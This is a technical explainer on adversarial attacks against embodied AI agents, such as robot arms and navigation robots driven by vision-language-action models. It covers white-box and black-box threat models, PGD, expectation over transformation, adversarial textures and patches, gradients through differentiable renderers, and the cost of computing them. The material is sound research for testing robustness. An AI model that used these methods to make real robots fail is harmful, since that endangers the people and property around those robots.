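# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks on embodied AI, and the cost of gradients through a renderer

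## What does an attacker have to know about a robot?

An embodied agent is a system that perceives through sensors and acts in a physical or simulated space, such as a robot arm on a workbench or a wheeled robot that navigates a house. An adversarial attack on such an agent deliberately changes something in its view so that it acts wrongly. The attacker usually changes only the appearance of things, for example by putting a new pattern on a mug or a printed sheet on a table. The robot's cameras and software are unchanged, but the arm misses the mug or the wheeled robot stops in the wrong room.

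Published adversarial attacks on robots differ widely in what the attacker needs. The strongest use a copy of the robot's model and a computer model of its surroundings to calculate which colours would do the most damage. Others use only the robot's outputs, or a different model that the attacker can download. How much an attack threatens a robot in use depends largely on whether an attacker could obtain what it requires.

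### Small changes with large effects

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a study of image-recognition networks. The study showed that a carefully chosen change to a photograph, too small for a person to notice, could make a network give the photograph almost any other label.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of much of a neural network. The network multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n input values by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, so shifts too small to notice individually can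 add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions tend to cancel.

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change to a colour value that the attacker allows. In one demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues set it to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Attacks on embodied agents often use a much larger budget. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) recoloured furniture with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows changes that a person can easily see.

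To find the most damaging change, attackers borrow the method that trains networks. Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient afresh and repeats. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the input image, and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a rule that keeps the result within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the step as

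xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ]

where xₜ is the image after t steps, θ the network's weights, y the correct answer and L the loss. The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only its direction, up or down, for each value. The attacker moves every value by the step size α. Then Π, the projection, takes any value that has strayed more than ε from the original and puts it back at the edge of the budget. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer uses the distance from that answer as the loss and steps downhill.

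PGD became a standard test partly because other attacks that use only gradients seem unlikely to do much better. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Their images were small pictures of digits and everyday objects, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks that use a patterned object filmed from many sides by a moving robot.

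Attacks in robotics often use a patch or a texture. A patch is a flat printed pattern placed in view of the camera. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) removed the limit on how much each colour value could change and allowed any pattern within a small area. One network classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, it chose "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. A texture is an image wrapped around a 3D object to colour its surface. In simulation the object is a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, and the attacker recolours it without altering its shape. A texture turns with its object, whereas a patch can lose its effect at an angle. Brown and colleagues advised keeping their printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright.

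### The loop from surface to action

A robot's policy is the model that turns observations and instructions into actions. It runs repeatedly, whereas an image classifier takes one picture and gives one answer. In many recent robots the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three components of a VLA. A visual encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the command, for instance seven numbers that move an arm and its gripper. Some VLAs also take in the positions of the robot's joints, and some output a short run of future actions from a single image.

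The robot then works in a loop. Light reflects off the surfaces in the room into the camera, which records an image. The policy computes an action from the image and the instruction, and the motors carry it out. The arm or the wheels have now moved, so the next image shows the room from a new position. Even simple tasks involve hundreds of images, according to *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which attacks robot arms through the textures of the objects they handle.

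The loop makes the attacker's job harder in some respects. Someone who can only repaint a mug does not directly control the pixels the policy receives, because lighting, distance and angle alter the mug's colours differently in every frame. The mug may also leave the picture before the decision that matters. But the loop also helps the attacker, because mistakes accumulate. An early wrong movement puts the robot in a position that its training may not have covered, and its later actions can then fail without further interference.

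An attacker could alter more than colour. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed attacks that use simulated 3D scenes. It counted 15 works that changed textures, seven that changed the shape of objects, five that changed their position, two that changed lighting and one that changed the camera. It attributes the prevalence of texture attacks to the field's origins in flat images.

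### Preparing for every view

An attack computed for one picture often stops working when the camera moves. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker first chooses the range of angles, distances, brightness and camera noise under which the attack has to work. At each step of the optimisation, the attacker draws a random batch of these conditions, computes the gradient under each, and updates the pattern using the average. After many steps, the pattern works on average across the whole range, but this takes many more gradient computations than an attack on one picture.

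For a flat picture, the conditions are rotation, scaling and recolouring. For a solid object, they include the whole process of forming an image, so the attacker needs a renderer, a program that computes a camera image from a description of objects, surfaces, lights and camera position. Athalye and colleagues averaged across 40 rendered views at each step, reusing up to 80 per cent of each batch because new views were slow to compute. In simulation, their 200 textures for ten objects produced the chosen wrong label in 83.4 per cent of views on average. They then printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, in colour and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59.

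EOT remains standard for robots. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) average over eight random distortions per update and make 14,000 updates, or 112,000 distortions for one patch. These distortions take little compute because they are applied to flat images. Each would take considerably more with a renderer in the loop.

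### Five parts of access

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. These definitions suit a model that receives its input as a file, but a robot's input comes from a room, and an attacker may know the model well and the room badly, or the reverse. For embodied agents, it is more useful to ask about five things separately.

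The most valuable thing for an attacker to know is the model's weights, because they let the attacker compute exact gradients. A white-box attack here means one that uses the victim model's weights and gradients, whatever it assumes about the room. According to NIST, the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. A high success rate in a white-box study is therefore good evidence that the model has a weakness, but poor evidence that anyone could exploit it. Access to the weights is sometimes realistic, though, because developers have published those of several VLAs, including the widely studied OpenVLA. If a company trains such a model further on private data, the attacker's copy only approximates the weights the company uses.

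An attacker without the model's weights may still receive its action outputs. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of patch attacks on VLAs, distinguishes the scores a model assigns to each possible action from the command sent to the motors. An attacker who has the scores and a path for gradients can run the white-box method, but one who has only the command can only measure how far it is from the desired wrong action and try another patch. Someone who films the robot has even less information, because the film shows the movement but not the numbers behind it.

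An attacker with access to the scene geometry and the renderer knows where objects are, what shape they have and how they will look to the camera. Yang and colleagues gave their attacker a textured 3D mesh of the house and a differentiable renderer, which also computes how the image would change with each scene parameter. Having the robot's simulator is not always enough. Chen and colleagues point out that MuJoCo, a common simulator, does not supply gradients for the appearance of objects.

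An attacker who repaints a chair in advance cannot know what instruction an owner will give a household robot. Yang and colleagues therefore withheld the instruction from their attacker, optimised each texture over a collection of instructions, and then tested it on new ones. Other attackers can use only the instruction. *SABER* (2026) describes attacks that change the wording of the command and leave the scene alone. Across several VLAs, these attacks cut task success by 20.6 per cent on average and lengthened the robots' action sequences by 55 per cent.

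An attacker may also need to know the path the robot has taken so far, because some policies use earlier images and every policy's current view depends on where its earlier actions led. An attacker who optimises over complete recordings of a task assumes that the robot will pass through much the same positions again. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) criticises earlier patch research for this assumption and restricts its attacker to a limited first part of the robot's movement. Yang and colleagues tested their textures on agents that had arrived by routes not used in the optimisation.

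### What "black-box" can mean

An attacker without the victim's weights has two main options. A query attack submits inputs to the victim and improves the adversarial pattern by comparing the outputs. A transfer attack develops the pattern on a surrogate, a model or renderer that the attacker controls, and then uses it on the victim without any queries. Transfer is possible because different networks share weaknesses. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that images built to fool one network often fooled another with a different number of layers or different training data.

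Researchers call both kinds "black-box", but they differ greatly in practice. A query attacker needs repeated use of the robot or its software interface, which the operator could limit or log. A transfer attacker doesn't need contact with the robot until they put the patch on the table, but they must make a good guess about what the robot runs.

Researchers have used "black box" loosely from the start. Brown and colleagues applied "blackbox" to a transfer attack, in which they trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. Mądry and colleagues write "black box/transfer" as if the two were the same, then liken transfer to evaluating the target on chosen inputs, which is a query attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* uses the term for an interface that returns the robot's actions. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) states that the term covers both querying and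 transfer, though its own attack is a transfer from a single surrogate VLA. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020), which studies agents that explore simulated houses to answer questions, treats the renderer as the black box. It computes altered textures with one renderer and moves them to another. Some attacks combine querying and transfer. NIST describes attackers who query the target to train a surrogate, and such an attack has the drawbacks of both.

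An attacker can need considerable knowledge of a robot even when the attack uses neither queries nor a surrogate VLA. Pang and colleagues build their patch using the public vision-language model from which a company trained its VLA. Their attacker must know, or guess, which public model that was, and the patches work best when the guess is right. The attacker also has a set of images and instructions typical of the robot's tasks. Pang and colleagues describe this setting as black-box, but by NIST's definitions it is closer to grey-box.

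### When the renderer is the physical world

Of the five parts of access, the model and the renderer decide which gradients an attacker can compute, and they vary independently.

| | Scene and renderer known | Scene and renderer unknown or approximated |
|---|---|---|
| **Model known** | Yang and colleagues: weights of a navigation agent and a 3D mesh of the house | Athalye and colleagues: weights of an image classifier; simulated views stand in for real photographs |
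| **Model unknown** | *Hidden in Plain Sight*, query setting: the attacker inserts the patch into the image by a known rule and receives only actions | Lu and colleagues: patch built on a surrogate VLA, with tests that include physical robots |

The lower left entry fits loosely, because inserting a flat patch into a finished image requires no 3D scene at all.

An attacker targeting a real robot can only build a substitute for the renderer, because the robot's images come from physical light, paint, a lens and a sensor. Building one takes sufficiently accurate knowledge of the shapes and positions of the objects in the place, its lamps and windows, the height and optics of the robot's camera, and the way a printer will distort the chosen colours. Hull and colleagues note that current tools can reconstruct textured 3D models from ordinary photographs, so a visitor with a phone might be able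 to gather some of this information.

It is uncertain how accurate the rendering has to be. Yang and colleagues tested their agent in reconstructed houses before any attack, and on one benchmark its success rate fell from 75.6 per cent with real photographs to 69.6 per cent with rendered images. That drop measures only the effect of rendering. They did not test whether a recoloured sofa would still mislead the agent through a real camera. The turtle and the baseball are more direct evidence, because their patterns were designed in simulation and still fooled a classifier in photographs. However, both are small objects, and no robot was moving around them.

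An attacker who lacks a good model of the place can widen the range of conditions in EOT until it probably includes the real ones, but this makes the attack more visible. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally requires a larger change to the object. For example, surviving rotation of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller change than surviving rotation, movement and changes of size together. With patches, a wider range requires a larger area rather than a larger change in colour. Brown and colleagues designed their patch to work without any knowledge of the scene. When they tested it on a phone app whose model they had not used, it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture.

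## How does a gradient pass from a robot's action back to an object's surface?

An attacker repainting a simulated mug with a texture of 512 by 512 texels, the small squares of colour that make up the texture, can change 786,432 colour values. The attacker could test one value by raising it slightly, rendering the scene again, running the policy and noting how the action changed, but would have to repeat this for every other value. With the policy's weights and a differentiable renderer, the attacker can find how a small change to each value would affect the action in one backward calculation.

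### Three factors in a chain

The calculation uses the chain rule. If a change in A alters B, and a change in B alters C, then the sensitivity of C to A is the product of the two sensitivities. Here the texture T alters the image I, the image alters the action a, and the action alters the loss L:

∂L/∂T = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂I · ∂I/∂T

Each factor gives the change in the upper quantity for a small change in the lower one.

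The attacker's goal determines ∂L/∂a. To make a robot arm fail in any way, Chen and colleagues record the action that the policy outputs for the unaltered object and push the new action as far from it as possible. To force a particular movement, they choose a wrong action and reduce the distance to it. Both losses suit an arm, whose actions are continuous numbers. The navigation agent that Yang and colleagues attacked instead picks either a neighbouring spot in the house or "stop". This choice has no useful gradient, because a slight change to the image usually leaves it the same, so they use the probabilities that the agent gives to the options. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the attacker's preferred option, summed over the steps of the route.

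The factor ∂a/∂I comes from the policy, and attacks on flat photographs use the same gradient. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and an action of seven numbers, a full table of sensitivities would have more than a million entries. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, avoids building this table by tracking only the effect on the loss. The backward pass through the policy takes in seven numbers and returns about 150,000, one for each colour value in the image.

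The renderer supplies ∂I/∂T, which measures how strongly each texel contributes to each pixel. A gradient-based attack on an object needs this factor, unlike an attack on an image, because it changes the object's texture rather than the pixels directly.

Some attacks on robots compute the loss from the model's detections instead of the robot's action. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) describes a patch attached to the object that a navigating robot is looking for. The attacker renders the robot's first-person view and computes a detection loss, which measures how well the model finds the object. The gradient doesn't account for the robot's movement, so the patch disrupts navigation only if a missed detection also sends the robot the wrong way.

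### One pixel by hand

Suppose that the centre of a pixel falls between two texels with brightness t₁ and t₂, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pixel lies closer to the first, so the renderer mixes them in the proportions 0.7 and 0.3. The surface is turned partly away from the lamp and sends only half of its full brightness to the camera. The pixel's colour is then

c = 0.5 × (0.7 t₁ + 0.3 t₂)

With t₁ = 0.6 and t₂ = 0.4, the colour is 0.27. Suppose also that the backward pass through the policy gives a loss gradient of −2 at this pixel, which means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.02. The chain rule multiplies this gradient by each texel's share in the pixel:

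∂L/∂t₁ = −2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.7

∂L/∂t₂ = −2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.3

An attacker who wants a higher loss therefore darkens both texels. Lowering each by 0.1 takes the pixel from 0.27 to 0.22 and raises the loss by about 0.1, with the first texel contributing 0.07 and the second 0.03. Both gradients would double under a lamp twice as bright. They would be close to zero in deep shadow, where repainting the mug would barely change the loss.

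A texel usually appears in several pixels and in many frames, and its gradient is the sum over all of them. Suppose the first texel also appears in a later frame, with a share of 0.2 in a pixel under the same light, and the loss gradient at that pixel is +1. The later frame adds 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.1, which brings the texel's total to −0.6. A change to the texel that helps the attack in one frame now hurts it in the other, so the attacker has to compromise. These conflicts make it harder to find a texture that works from many viewpoints than to find a change to one photograph.

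A texel that appears in no frame has a gradient of zero, unless the renderer simulates light bouncing from it onto something visible. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, optimised a pattern on a sphere and found that only the part facing the camera changed significantly. A robot approaching the sphere from behind would see a nearly unchanged surface.

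Once the attacker has the gradients, the update resembles the one for flat images. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which attacks camera-guided robots through the texture of a 3D object, uses a typical rule. The attacker averages the gradient over camera distances and angles using EOT, divides the average by its length, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and clips colour values to the range 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues add a mask that sets the gradient to zero everywhere except on the chosen piece of furniture, because a single texture file covers their whole house.

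Chen and colleagues add one factor to the chain by optimising a colour at each vertex, a corner point of the mesh's triangles, instead of optimising the texels directly. Each texel's colour is a weighted mixture of the colours at the three corners of its triangle, so the gradient at a vertex is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the texels in the triangles that meet there. The object has far fewer vertices than texels, so the attacker searches among smoother patterns, which Chen and colleagues expect to depend less on the quirks of one model.

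### Why shape is harder than colour

A rendered image is easiest to differentiate with respect to surface colour. If the shapes, lamps and camera stay fixed and the surface is matt, each pixel is a weighted sum of texel colours, and the weights do not depend on the colours. A pixel's derivative with respect to a texel's colour is that texel's weight, and it holds even for large colour changes until the pixel reaches the limit of the camera's range. The attacker still has to recompute the gradient after every step, because the policy is far from linear.

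Shape and position behave differently because they determine what is visible. For example, a renderer that tests only the centre of each pixel might draw a white mug in front of a black table. If the mug's edge lies a tenth of a pixel short of a pixel's centre, that pixel is black. It stays black if the edge moves a twentieth of a pixel towards the centre, and turns white if the edge then moves another tenth. The derivative of the pixel's colour with respect to the mug's position is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. An attacker who followed this gradient would conclude that moving the mug has no effect.

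*Beyond the Patch* lists rasterisation, the step in which a renderer works out which triangle covers each pixel, among the operations that block gradients in standard robot simulators. For a texture attack, the difficulty is only that the simulator does not output the derivative of the triangle's colour, which is an ordinary derivative once the renderer has settled which triangle covers a pixel. Chen and colleagues mark the attacked object's pixels with a mask of ones and zeros. The mask carries no gradient, but the attack doesn't need one because repainting a mug does not move its outline.

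An attacker can change shape without solving the edge problem, but only by ignoring part of the effect. Hull and colleagues give the update rule from *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, an attack from 2019:

V′ = V − γ · ∂C/∂I · ∂I/∂N · ∂N/∂V

Here V stands for the vertex positions, N for the directions the triangles face, C for the cost function the attacker wants to reduce, and γ for the step size. Moving a vertex tilts the triangles around it, and the light they receive changes gradually, so this change has a gradient. The rule has no term for a triangle that comes into view or disappears behind another.

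Three techniques recover the missing part. Soft rasterisation replaces the yes-or-no test with a coverage value that falls off gradually with distance from the edge. In a simplified form, the coverage is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/σ)), where d is the distance from the pixel's centre to the edge, positive inside the triangle, and σ sets the width of the blur. For the white mug, with d = −0.1 and σ = 0.1 pixels, the pixel has a brightness of 0.27 instead of 0. Moving the edge 0.05 pixels closer raises the brightness to 0.38, so the gradient is no longer zero. A larger σ lets more distant triangles influence the pixel, which helps when an object has far to move. However, it also makes objects look blurred and partly transparent, so the policy receives images that its camera would never produce.

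Anti-aliasing treats a pixel as a small square. If the mug covers 40 per cent of the square, the pixel has a brightness of 0.4, and moving the edge outward by a tenth of a pixel's width raises it to 0.5. The image stays sharp, but the gradient comes only from pixels that an outline crosses. If a better position for the mug is several pixels away, the pixels in between contribute no gradient towards it.

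Edge sampling is used in ray tracing, in which the renderer estimates each pixel by following many random rays of light. A pixel's derivative has two parts. Ordinary rays capture the first, which comes from gradual colour changes inside each visible region. The second comes from the boundaries between regions, and equals the colour difference across the boundary times the boundary's speed, summed along its length. Random rays almost never land on a boundary, so the renderer has to find the edges, including those of shadows and reflections, and place extra samples on them.

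Most attackers avoid the problem by not altering the object's shape, which helps explain why texture attacks are the most common kind in the survey by Hull and colleagues. This may not make their attacks much less effective, since *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* reports that altered textures fooled agents more often than altered shapes did under the same limit on the change in the rendered image. Shape attacks also need extra loss terms to keep the mesh smooth and stop its surfaces from passing through each other.

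*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* optimises a patch's opacity as well as its colours. If a patch with brightness p and opacity o covers a background with brightness b, the pixel's brightness is o × p + (1 − o) × b, and its derivative with respect to o is p − b. The attacker can therefore follow a gradient to fade parts of the patch in and out while its outer edge stays fixed.

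### What each kind of renderer leaves out

Every differentiable renderer computes gradients through a simplified model of the scene. If the model leaves out a shadow, the attacker's gradient is exact for a room without that shadow but only approximate for the real room. The main families of differentiable renderers differ in what they simplify.

| Family | Examples | What it models | What it usually leaves out |
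|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh rasterisers | Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, PyTorch3D, nvdiffrast | Triangles, textures, simple direct light | Shadows, light that bounces between objects, mirror reflections |
| Physically based ray tracing | Mitsuba 3 | Paths of light, shadows, glossy and transparent materials, indirect light | Moving objects, complex weather, the robot's own physics |
| Learned scenes | Neural radiance fields, Gaussian splatting | The appearance of a real place, learned from photographs | Separate lamps and materials, solid surfaces that a robot can touch, areas that no photograph shows |

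Mesh rasterisers project each vertex into the image, then find the triangle nearest to the camera at each pixel, look up its texture there and apply a simple lighting rule. They differ mainly in how they handle edges. The Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, released in 2018 and used in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, draws sharp edges, but its backward pass treats a pixel's colour as changing gradually as an edge approaches. PyTorch3D, which Yang and colleagues used, can blend several nearby triangles in each pixel, as in soft rasterisation. Nvdiffrast, which Chen and colleagues used, relies on anti-aliasing. For a texture attack on a fixed shape, these differences matter much less than how the renderer handles light. Chen and colleagues describe the light on their object with only three quantities: the general brightness of the room, the strength of the light that the surface scatters,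 and the reflectance of the material.

Mitsuba 3 follows rays of light as they bounce around the scene. A red wall can tint a white mug beside it, so the gradient includes how repainting the wall would change the mug's colour. For edges, Mitsuba 3 offers methods related to edge sampling. It uses random rays, so its images and gradients contain noise, which falls as the number of rays rises. Phute and colleagues chose Mitsuba over PyTorch3D because its images are more realistic. They also point out that neither program simulates complex weather or the movement of objects, which is why many researchers prefer game engines despite their lack of gradients.

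A learned scene can be rendered without a mesh. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a model, trained on photographs taken from known positions, that gives a density and a colour for every point in space. To compute a pixel, the renderer samples points along the line of sight and adds up their colours, each weighted by the point's opacity and by the share of light that gets past the points in front of it. If the first point has an opacity of 0.6 and the point behind it is solid, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Gaussian splatting applies the same weighting to many soft, coloured blobs. Because opacity changes gradually through space in both methods, even at the edges of objects, gradients for shape need no special treatment.

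An attacker who can photograph a place but has no 3D model of it could rebuild it as a NeRF. *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues, 2023) does this for driving scenes and inserts cars and other objects captured in the same way. It stores each object's colours on a 3D grid and lets the attack change only those colours. The renderer combines object and background according to opacity and depth, so an inserted car can hide the road behind it, but this does not make the car cast a shadow on the road. A standard NeRF also learns a surface's colour together with the light that fell on it when the photographs were taken, so the attacker cannot easily test the same texture at another time of day.

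### The next view depends on the last action

The chain from loss to texture covers a single frame, but in the robot's loop each action also alters the next frame. Let xₜ stand for the position of the robot and its camera at step t, and let f be the rule of motion that gives the next position from the current position and action. The texture now affects the image in two ways:

dIₜ/dT = ∂Iₜ/∂T + ∂Iₜ/∂xₜ · dxₜ/dT

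dxₜ₊₁/dT = ∂f/∂xₜ · dxₜ/dT + ∂f/∂aₜ · ∂aₜ/∂Iₜ · dIₜ/dT

The first line sums a direct effect and an indirect one. The mug looks different, and the robot is also looking at it from a different place because of what it saw earlier. The second line carries any displacement forward to the next step and adds the effect of the latest action.

Many attacks treat the robot's path as independent of the texture by setting dxₜ/dT to zero. The gradient is then a sum of terms computed separately for each frame. Some attackers take the robot's positions from a recording made without the attack. Others periodically rerun the robot with the current texture, which corrects the positions, but the gradient still omits the texture's effect on them.

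Ignoring how a robot's drift changes its view makes an attack look too strong if the policy recovers well and too weak if it doesn't. Suppose a texture pushes a wheeled robot 1 cm to the left at every step, and the policy corrects half of any displacement it observes. The robot is 1 cm off course after one step, 1.5 cm after two and 1.75 cm after three, and it never drifts more than 2 cm. An attacker who only adds up the pushes would predict 3 cm after three steps and 10 cm after ten. Now suppose the displaced view is unfamiliar and the policy steers further the wrong way, by half the displacement. The drift is then 1 cm, 2.5 cm and 4.75 cm over the first three steps, but the attacker would still predict 3 cm after the third.

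Yang and colleagues choose the agent's route in advance, and their loss assumes at each step that the agent has followed it so far. If the agent takes a different turn at the first step, it sees the sofa from places that the optimisation may never have included. For the same reason, the attack worked better when the attacker rendered more viewpoints along the route. With one rendered viewpoint, 4.08 per cent of test agents reached the attacker's destination, compared with 12.25 per cent with two and 19.05 per cent with three. The agents moved freely in these tests, so the extra viewpoints helped even though the gradient contained no term for motion.

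A gradient without motion also gives no information about which errors will have lasting consequences. An error of one centimetre may be harmless while the arm is crossing the table but ruin the task as the gripper closes. Chen and colleagues compensate with a rule of thumb that gives more weight to frames in which the image is changing quickly or the pace of change shifts abruptly, assuming that these mark turning points in the task. In one example, the weight was 0.20 at the start and 0.90 during the grasp. Against OpenVLA in simulation, this weighting raised the task failure rate to 88.1 per cent, from 82.1 per cent with equal weights. The modest difference suggests that a fixed path is a tolerable approximation for this attack, or that the rule captures only part of what the missing gradient would supply.

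The most direct measurement of how much a recorded path weakens an attack comes from self-driving vehicles. *Adv3D* (2023), from the company Waabi, changed the shape of a vehicle ahead of a simulated self-driving truck in 100 highway scenes. It searched for the most harmful shape twice, once with the truck held to its recorded path and once with the truck free to react. It then tested the results of both searches with the truck driving itself. The shapes found using the recorded path left the truck's score for detecting other vehicles almost unchanged, at 88.3 compared with 88.2 for the original vehicles. The shapes found in the reactive simulation lowered the score to 80.1.

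The loss varied between tests. For a second driving system, shapes from the recorded path did not harm perception but made the ride almost as jerky as shapes from the reactive simulation did. In a single scene where the surrounding traffic could also react, shapes from the recorded path lowered the detection score from 98.7 to 59.3, while those from the reactive simulation lowered it to 52.1. The experiment also differs from a texture attack in that the truck used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the attacker searched without gradients. The results therefore show that optimising for the wrong positions weakens the attack, but they do not isolate the effect of omitting motion from a gradient.

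*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* found that a change of path weakened its attack much less. The attack computes the texture gradient as a weighted sum over the three past views that most influenced the agent's answer. On tasks that began ten steps from the target, the agent answered 51.42 per cent of questions correctly without an attack and 6.05 per cent with one. When the agent started from new places, its accuracy under the same textures was 8.19 per cent. The agent had to name a colour or a room, and it can answer wrongly without being in an exact position. A robot arm that has to close its gripper on a handle is likely to be more sensitive to the path.

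An attacker can include motion in the gradient, but the studies that have done so kept only part of it. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) altered the paths of other cars to cause collisions with a self-driving car. The other cars affect the distance between vehicles directly, through the rules of motion, and indirectly, through what the self-driving car sees and does in response. When the gradient included only the direct effect, the attack caused collisions in 82.5 per cent of scenarios. When it included both effects, the attack caused collisions in 75.8 per cent for the same computing time, because each full gradient took longer to compute. The best method without gradients reached 68.3 per cent.

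A texture attack cannot leave out the gradient through the renderer and the policy, because paint affects a robot's motion only through them. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues compute a gradient that runs from an object's colours through the image, the steering and the car's motion to the car's distance from the intended route, summed over every step of the drive. They omit only ∂Iₜ/∂xₜ, the change in the image when the camera moves. The gradient therefore includes the lasting effect of an early steering error on the car's position, but not the policy's response to the view from that new position. This incomplete gradient was still good enough to produce textures that diverted a small radio-controlled car in a real setting.

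Restoring the last term would bring back the edge problem in a mesh renderer, because every outline shifts when the camera moves. Robot arms add further discontinuities, because a gripper either touches a handle or misses it. Errors also multiply over hundreds of steps. In the example of the wheeled robot that steers the wrong way, a displacement grows by half at each step and is 58 times as large after ten steps. Hanselmann and colleagues nevertheless expect the feedback through renderer and policy to become more important as driving policies become harder to fool.

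## What makes differentiating through a renderer expensive?

An attacker who optimises a texture needs thousands of gradients, one for every image in every update. A simple formula gives the approximate time for a whole attack:

time ≈ U × E × V × (R₁ + R₂ + M₁ + M₂)

U is the number of updates to the texture. E is the number of episodes in each batch, where an episode is one run of the robot through its task. V is the number of views, or images, that the attacker renders for each episode. The bracket is the time for one image: R₁ to render it, M₁ to run the policy on it, M₂ to take the gradient back through the policy, and R₂ to take it back through the renderer.

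Suppose an attacker makes 500 updates, each using one episode seen from three viewpoints, with eight random transformations of each view. Each update then needs 24 images, so the whole attack needs 12,000 passes, one per image. At 0.1 seconds per pass the attack takes 20 minutes, and at 5 seconds it takes 16.7 hours. Splitting the images across eight graphics processors (GPUs) would cut the 16.7 hours to about two, but use the same total GPU time.

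Most episodes are much longer than three frames. If the same attacker used every frame of a 200-frame episode, the attack would need 800,000 passes, which would take 22 hours at 0.1 seconds each or 46 days at 5 seconds each.

### What makes each part grow

The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of frames and EOT samples. Both factors add passes in Chen and colleagues' attack, because its loss averages over several sampled views at every step of the robot's movement. An attacker who periodically reruns the robot to update its positions must also run the simulator and make extra forward passes through the policy.

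The time for each render depends on the image resolution, the number of triangles in the mesh and, in a ray tracer, the number of rays per pixel and bounces per ray. Halving the noise in a ray-traced image takes four times as many rays. The time for each policy pass depends on none of these if the policy shrinks every image to a fixed size, as many VLAs do. It grows with the size of the network and the number of cameras or past images the network takes in.

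Attackers can reduce rendering computation by differentiating through less of the scene. Yang and colleagues render only some viewpoints along the route because, they say, differentiable rendering takes a lot of memory and computation. They also render only the parts of each panorama that contain the attacked object. Chen and colleagues use the ordinary simulator to draw the robot, the table and the other objects, and use the differentiable renderer only for the attacked object. Neither group's method reduces the policy's computation, because the policy still receives a complete image.

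### Little extra arithmetic, much more memory

Computing a single gradient by testing the colour values of a 512 by 512 texture one at a time would take about 11 hours at 0.05 seconds per forward pass. Reverse-mode differentiation, the general method behind backpropagation, needs only one forward and one backward pass.

The backward pass involves only a few times as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because each forward step has a short counterpart. Suppose the renderer multiplies a texel's brightness t by the light s to get the colour c = t × s. Going backward, the program already has ∂L/∂c and computes

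∂L/∂t = ∂L/∂c × s

∂L/∂s = ∂L/∂c × t

Each multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass. Additions, exponentials and other elementary operations also need only a few backward operations each, so the ratio of backward to forward computation does not depend on the number of inputs.

But the backward step needs the values of s and t, and it needs the most recent results first. A program that only renders can overwrite an intermediate result once the next step has used it, but one that also differentiates has to keep the result until the backward pass returns to it, or recover it another way. *Path Replay Backpropagation* (Vicini, Speierer and Jakob, 2021) estimates that a GPU performing a trillion operations per second would produce about four terabytes of intermediate results every second. The GPU used in the paper, an NVIDIA TITAN RTX, had 23 GiB of memory.

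Differentiating through a ray tracer takes the most memory, because the number of stored results grows with the pixels, the rays per pixel and the bounces per ray. Vicini and colleagues rendered a translucent dragon, in which light scatters many times below the surface, at 640 by 360 pixels with one ray per pixel. Even at this low quality, standard automatic differentiation soon filled the GPU's memory as they allowed more bounces.

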